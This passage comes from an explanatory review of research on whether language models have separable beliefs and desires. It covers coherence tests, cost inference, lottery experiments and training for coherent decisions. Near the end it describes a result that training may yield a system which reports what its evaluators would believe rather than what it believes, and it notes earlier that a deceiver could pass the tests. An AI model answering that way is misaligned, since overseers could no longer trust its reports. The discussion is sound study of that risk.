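More observations cannot help, because all three explanations predict the same acts in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, does not work either. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the agent is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what it does. Reversing both the rewards and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length of a description. They argue that a realistic account of a person is likely to be more complicated than these explanations, because it has to include human biases.

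Preferences may still be knowable despite this. We reject the second explanation because we know a lot about people, including that they complain when they get wet. But treating complaints as a sign of frustrated desires is also an assumption, and it cannot be derived from the policy alone. Requiring α to be positive in the softmax rule is a similar assumption, because it rules out agents who aim for the worst outcome. The language model studies described below all rely on such assumptions.

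### Whether stated probabilities account for choices

Language models are unusually convenient subjects because an experimenter can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, each time in a new conversation, so that stating a probability cannot influence its later choice. It is harder to know whether the stated probability is related to the choice at all.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised two tests of this that do not require knowing the model's utilities. The tests apply to any agent that roughly maximises expected utility, including agents that follow the softmax rule, agents whose tastes vary at random, and agents that balance utility against staying close to a default policy.

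One test is whether the stated probability includes everything the agent knows that affects its choice. Suppose someone says every morning that there is a 30% chance of rain, but takes an umbrella mostly on days when it does rain. They evidently know more than they say. In general, once we know the stated probability, learning the act should not help us predict the truth any better. The other test is whether an agent that states a higher probability that a patient is ill also favors acts that are better if the patient is ill.

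Yamin and colleagues asked four models from 2025 to diagnose heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions. In each case the model stated a probability for the condition and could diagnose it, rule it out, or defer. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the act contained information about the patient's true condition that the stated probability left out. Yamin and colleagues measured this information by how much adding the act reduced the error in predicting the true condition from the stated probability.

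| Model | Average reduction in error from adding the act |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% |

The reductions were small for three of the models, and for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning the average was not clearly different from zero. The reductions also varied by task, averaging 16% for heart disease and 2% for fever. Choices clearly moved in the right direction in nine of the 16 combinations of model and task, and clearly moved in the wrong direction only for Llama on fever. The other six were compatible with no movement between some levels of stated probability.

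The stated probabilities are therefore a decent but incomplete summary of what guides the stronger models' choices. A model that passed both tests would choose exactly like some roughly rational agent that held the stated beliefs. As Yamin and colleagues acknowledge, this would not prove that the model held those beliefs, since a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

The tests also depend on a decision about what counts as a belief. Yamin and colleagues require utility to depend only on the act and the patient's true condition, not on the evidence. Without this rule, they could explain any behavior by attributing to the model a preference for a certain diagnosis given certain symptoms. They admit that no observation could distinguish such a preference from a belief about the illness, and choose to call it a belief.

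### Inferring costs from diagnoses

If we accept a model's stated probabilities, we can infer its apparent utilities from its choices. A doctor who diagnoses an illness at a probability of 30% must consider missing it at least 0.7/0.3 = 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If the doctor's real credence is 60%, the same diagnosis shows only that they consider missing the illness at least 0.67 times as bad, so a mistake about their beliefs leads to a mistake about their desires.

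In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (May 2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues applied this reasoning to the same models and diagnostic tasks. They used the softmax rule to find the relative penalties for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained each model's decisions. They then asked the models what penalties they were using. The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched the best act under each set of penalties.

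| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its decisions | Inferred costs when the prompt included its own stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The inferred costs have an advantage over the reported ones because Yamin and colleagues chose them to fit these decisions. Some of the models also deferred almost every time on some tasks, which is easy to fit by setting a low cost for deferral. Even so, the reported costs predicted the models' decisions poorly.

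The last column shows that models decided more consistently when the prompt included the probability they had given in another conversation, and GPT-5 with high reasoning became perfectly consistent. If the models had already been basing their decisions on that probability, repeating it should have made little difference. Including it also lowered the inferred utility of deferring.

If beliefs and desires are separate, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. Yamin and colleagues told the models to use particular costs, then compared how much the models' decisions improved with the improvement expected if only the costs had changed. The correlation was 0.56, rising to 0.91 when they used the costs the models had actually adopted, which often differed slightly from those in the instructions. Changing the models' desires therefore worked roughly as the theory predicts.

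When Yamin and colleagues gave models accurate probabilities, the correlation between expected and actual improvement was −0.26 with the costs held fixed. It reached 0.75 only when they let the costs change too. So a prompt that should have altered only beliefs also altered the apparent desires. A model with separate beliefs and desires could still behave this way if it took an explicit probability as a hint to stop deferring. But an observer who relied on the original costs would have made bad predictions.

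### Why more choices may not help

Both of these studies started from stated probabilities. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (July 2026), Helzner explains why it is hard to infer beliefs and utilities from choices alone. Each option affects a choice only through its expected utility, so a change in beliefs can nearly cancel a change in utilities. The cancellation is less exact than in a Jeffrey–Bolker rotation, but with a realistic amount of data it causes much the same difficulty in separating beliefs from utilities.

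Lotteries with stated odds rule out the rotation and, in principle, also solve this problem. If the agent accepts the odds, its choices depend only on its utilities and its sensitivity α. Helzner proves that a set of lotteries with sufficiently varied odds determines both. With three possible outcomes, the set must contain at least three lotteries.

In practice, the lotteries hardly helped. Helzner simulated 100 agents and compared 50 ordinary choices under uncertainty with a mix of 25 ordinary and 25 lottery choices. Replacing half the choices with lotteries narrowed the uncertainty about utilities by only 0.8% and did not make the estimates more accurate. The sensitivity parameter α was much easier to estimate. Increasing the number of ordinary choices from 25 to 50 reduced its error by 27%.

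The simulated agents' low sensitivity explains part of this. A typical α was about 1, with utilities from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. Suppose such an agent can have the middle outcome for certain or toss a coin for the best or the worst. It will choose the middle outcome 57% of the time if that outcome is worth 0.8 to it, and 50% of the time if it is worth 0.5. In 25 choices, that is a difference of about two, which could easily be due to chance. With an α of 20, the agent that values the middle outcome at 0.8 would choose it almost every time, and a few choices would be enough to tell the two agents apart.

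Helzner recommends collecting better data with lotteries of this kind, using larger samples, and making stronger prior assumptions about utilities. Several of these are probably needed at once, because even the best lotteries reveal little about an agent that chooses almost at random.

Helzner also applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024. In one task they decided which insurance claims to investigate, and in the other they chose between gambles on urns with partly unknown contents. They made about 300 choices in each task at each of five temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). As the temperature rose from 0 to 1.5, GPT-4o's estimated α fell from 110 to 52 in the gambling task. It also fell in the insurance task. The results for Claude were inconclusive.

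The choices could not determine the model's beliefs. Each task involved 30 claims or gambles, which provide at most 29 independent comparisons of expected utility, but describing the beliefs took 64 or 96 free parameters. More choices among the same 30 items could not have helped. We can therefore learn how consistently a system pursues its goals, assuming a particular model of choice, without learning what it believes or wants.

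### Training a model to keep them apart

A model that doesn't separate beliefs from utilities by itself can perhaps learn to. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, using 200 cases written from 20 datasets on subjects such as finance, medicine and education. In one case, a student has failed every course so far, and the model has to decide whether to offer academic support. Unneeded support costs 100 and a preventable dropout costs 1,000, so support is worthwhile once the probability of dropping out reaches 100/1,100, or about 9%.

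Yamin and colleagues first asked the model for a probability based on the evidence alone. They then gave it the same evidence with costs attached, and asked for a probability and a decision. They used five pairs of costs, eight descriptions of the decision and two repetitions, for a total of 16,000 prompts per prompting style.

Before training, when the models were asked to answer directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted their stated probabilities. The stakes also changed those probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation would explain. Under Savage's theory, a dropout should not become more likely because its consequences are worse.

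The training examples paired each model's own original probability with the decision that followed from it, so the models learned no new facts about the cases. After training, the shift in probabilities fell to between 0.02 and 0.12. Decisions also improved, most of all when the models learned to write out the calculation. Three of them then got fewer than 2% of their decisions wrong on familiar types of description.

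Keeping a belief stable and applying a utility transferred differently. Descriptions unlike those in training caused more wrong decisions but hardly affected the probabilities. Models that answered directly made nearly as good decisions on unfamiliar subjects as on familiar ones, but their probabilities shifted two to three times as much. This is some evidence that the two skills are separate in these models. However, the training examples were designed to teach this separation, so the results cannot show that models have it naturally.

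Yamin and colleagues also replaced one or both costs with irrelevant details in half of the prompts. The untrained models, answering directly, identified what was missing in 11% to 43% of all cases. Training raised this to between 85% and 99.7%, but left them worse at deciding than models that specialised in complete cases. For five of the six models, the best arrangement was to have one trained model check whether both costs were present and another make the decision. This gave the right answer in 88% to 99% of cases.

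These results show that a small model can learn to report a probability, keep it the same when the stakes change, and combine it with costs. Yamin and colleagues compared decisions only with the probabilities that the models reported, so the models may also have beliefs that they did not report.

### The limits of training for honesty

If a system reported its beliefs honestly, we would not have to infer them, but *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) proves that a broad class of training methods cannot guarantee honest reports. Suppose people reward a system for correct answers about whether computer code works, and never make a mistake during training. The system could learn to say what it believes, or to say what its evaluators would believe. These answers differ only when the code contains a flaw too subtle for the evaluators to notice.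 Training may produce either kind of system if it does not favour one highly capable system over another. The theorem assumes that the system can adapt optimally to any change in its environment, that it and the evaluators describe the world with the same variables, and that the evaluators would make mistakes in some situation outside training. It does not establish how likely training is to produce a system that says what its evaluators would believe, and it does not rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings.

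### An experiment to separate them

None of these studies combines all the data needed to decide whether a language model has separate beliefs and desires. A suitable experiment could begin by measuring the penalties at which a model changes its decision. Suppose a model's credence that a patient is ill is 30%, and it gives missed illnesses twice the weight its instructions specify. It will switch to diagnosing the illness when the stated penalty for a miss is 0.7 / (0.3 × 2) = 1.17 times that for a false alarm. An observer who assumed that it followed the instructions exactly would infer a credence of 46%.

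The experimenter could then replace the medical evidence with stated odds, keep the costs the same, and look for the odds at which the model switches. It would switch at 30%, because the extra concern about missed illnesses affects both situations equally. Lotteries serve the same purpose in Helzner's model, but here the experimenter can choose the odds to give the clearest answer. In the May study, models were less willing to defer when given an explicit probability, so both versions should contain one, though in the medical version it could be about something irrelevant.

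The next step would be to use this credence to predict other decisions. If the model has a single belief about the patient, the same 30% should explain whether it orders a test, how it bets on the diagnosis, and what it advises when the costs are reversed. New evidence should change all these decisions as a single new credence would, and new instructions about costs should leave the credence unchanged. In the February study, Yamin and colleagues tested part of this by asking for probabilities under a scoring rule that rewards accuracy. The answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed about as much as they did when the original question was repeated, while Llama's changed considerably more. The test compared each model's stated probabilities with one another but not with its decisions.

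The experimenter should fit the credences and costs to some combinations of evidence, costs and decisions, then use them to predict the model's choices in the rest. The rival hypothesis is that the model has learned a separate habit for each kind of decision. If a shared credence predicts these choices no better than separate habits do, the model has no belief about the patient in the sense that decision theory requires. If it predicts them much better, and changing the costs does not change the credence, beliefs and desires are separable in the model's behavior.

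Even this would only show that the description fits, as Meacham and Weisberg's objection to Savage implies. To find out whether the model contains anything that corresponds to the description, researchers would need to do to a language model what Doering and colleagues did to their network, but without having built the components themselves: find internal activity that represents the probability of illness and change it. Every decision that depends on that patient's illness should then change, while decisions with stated odds should stay the same.
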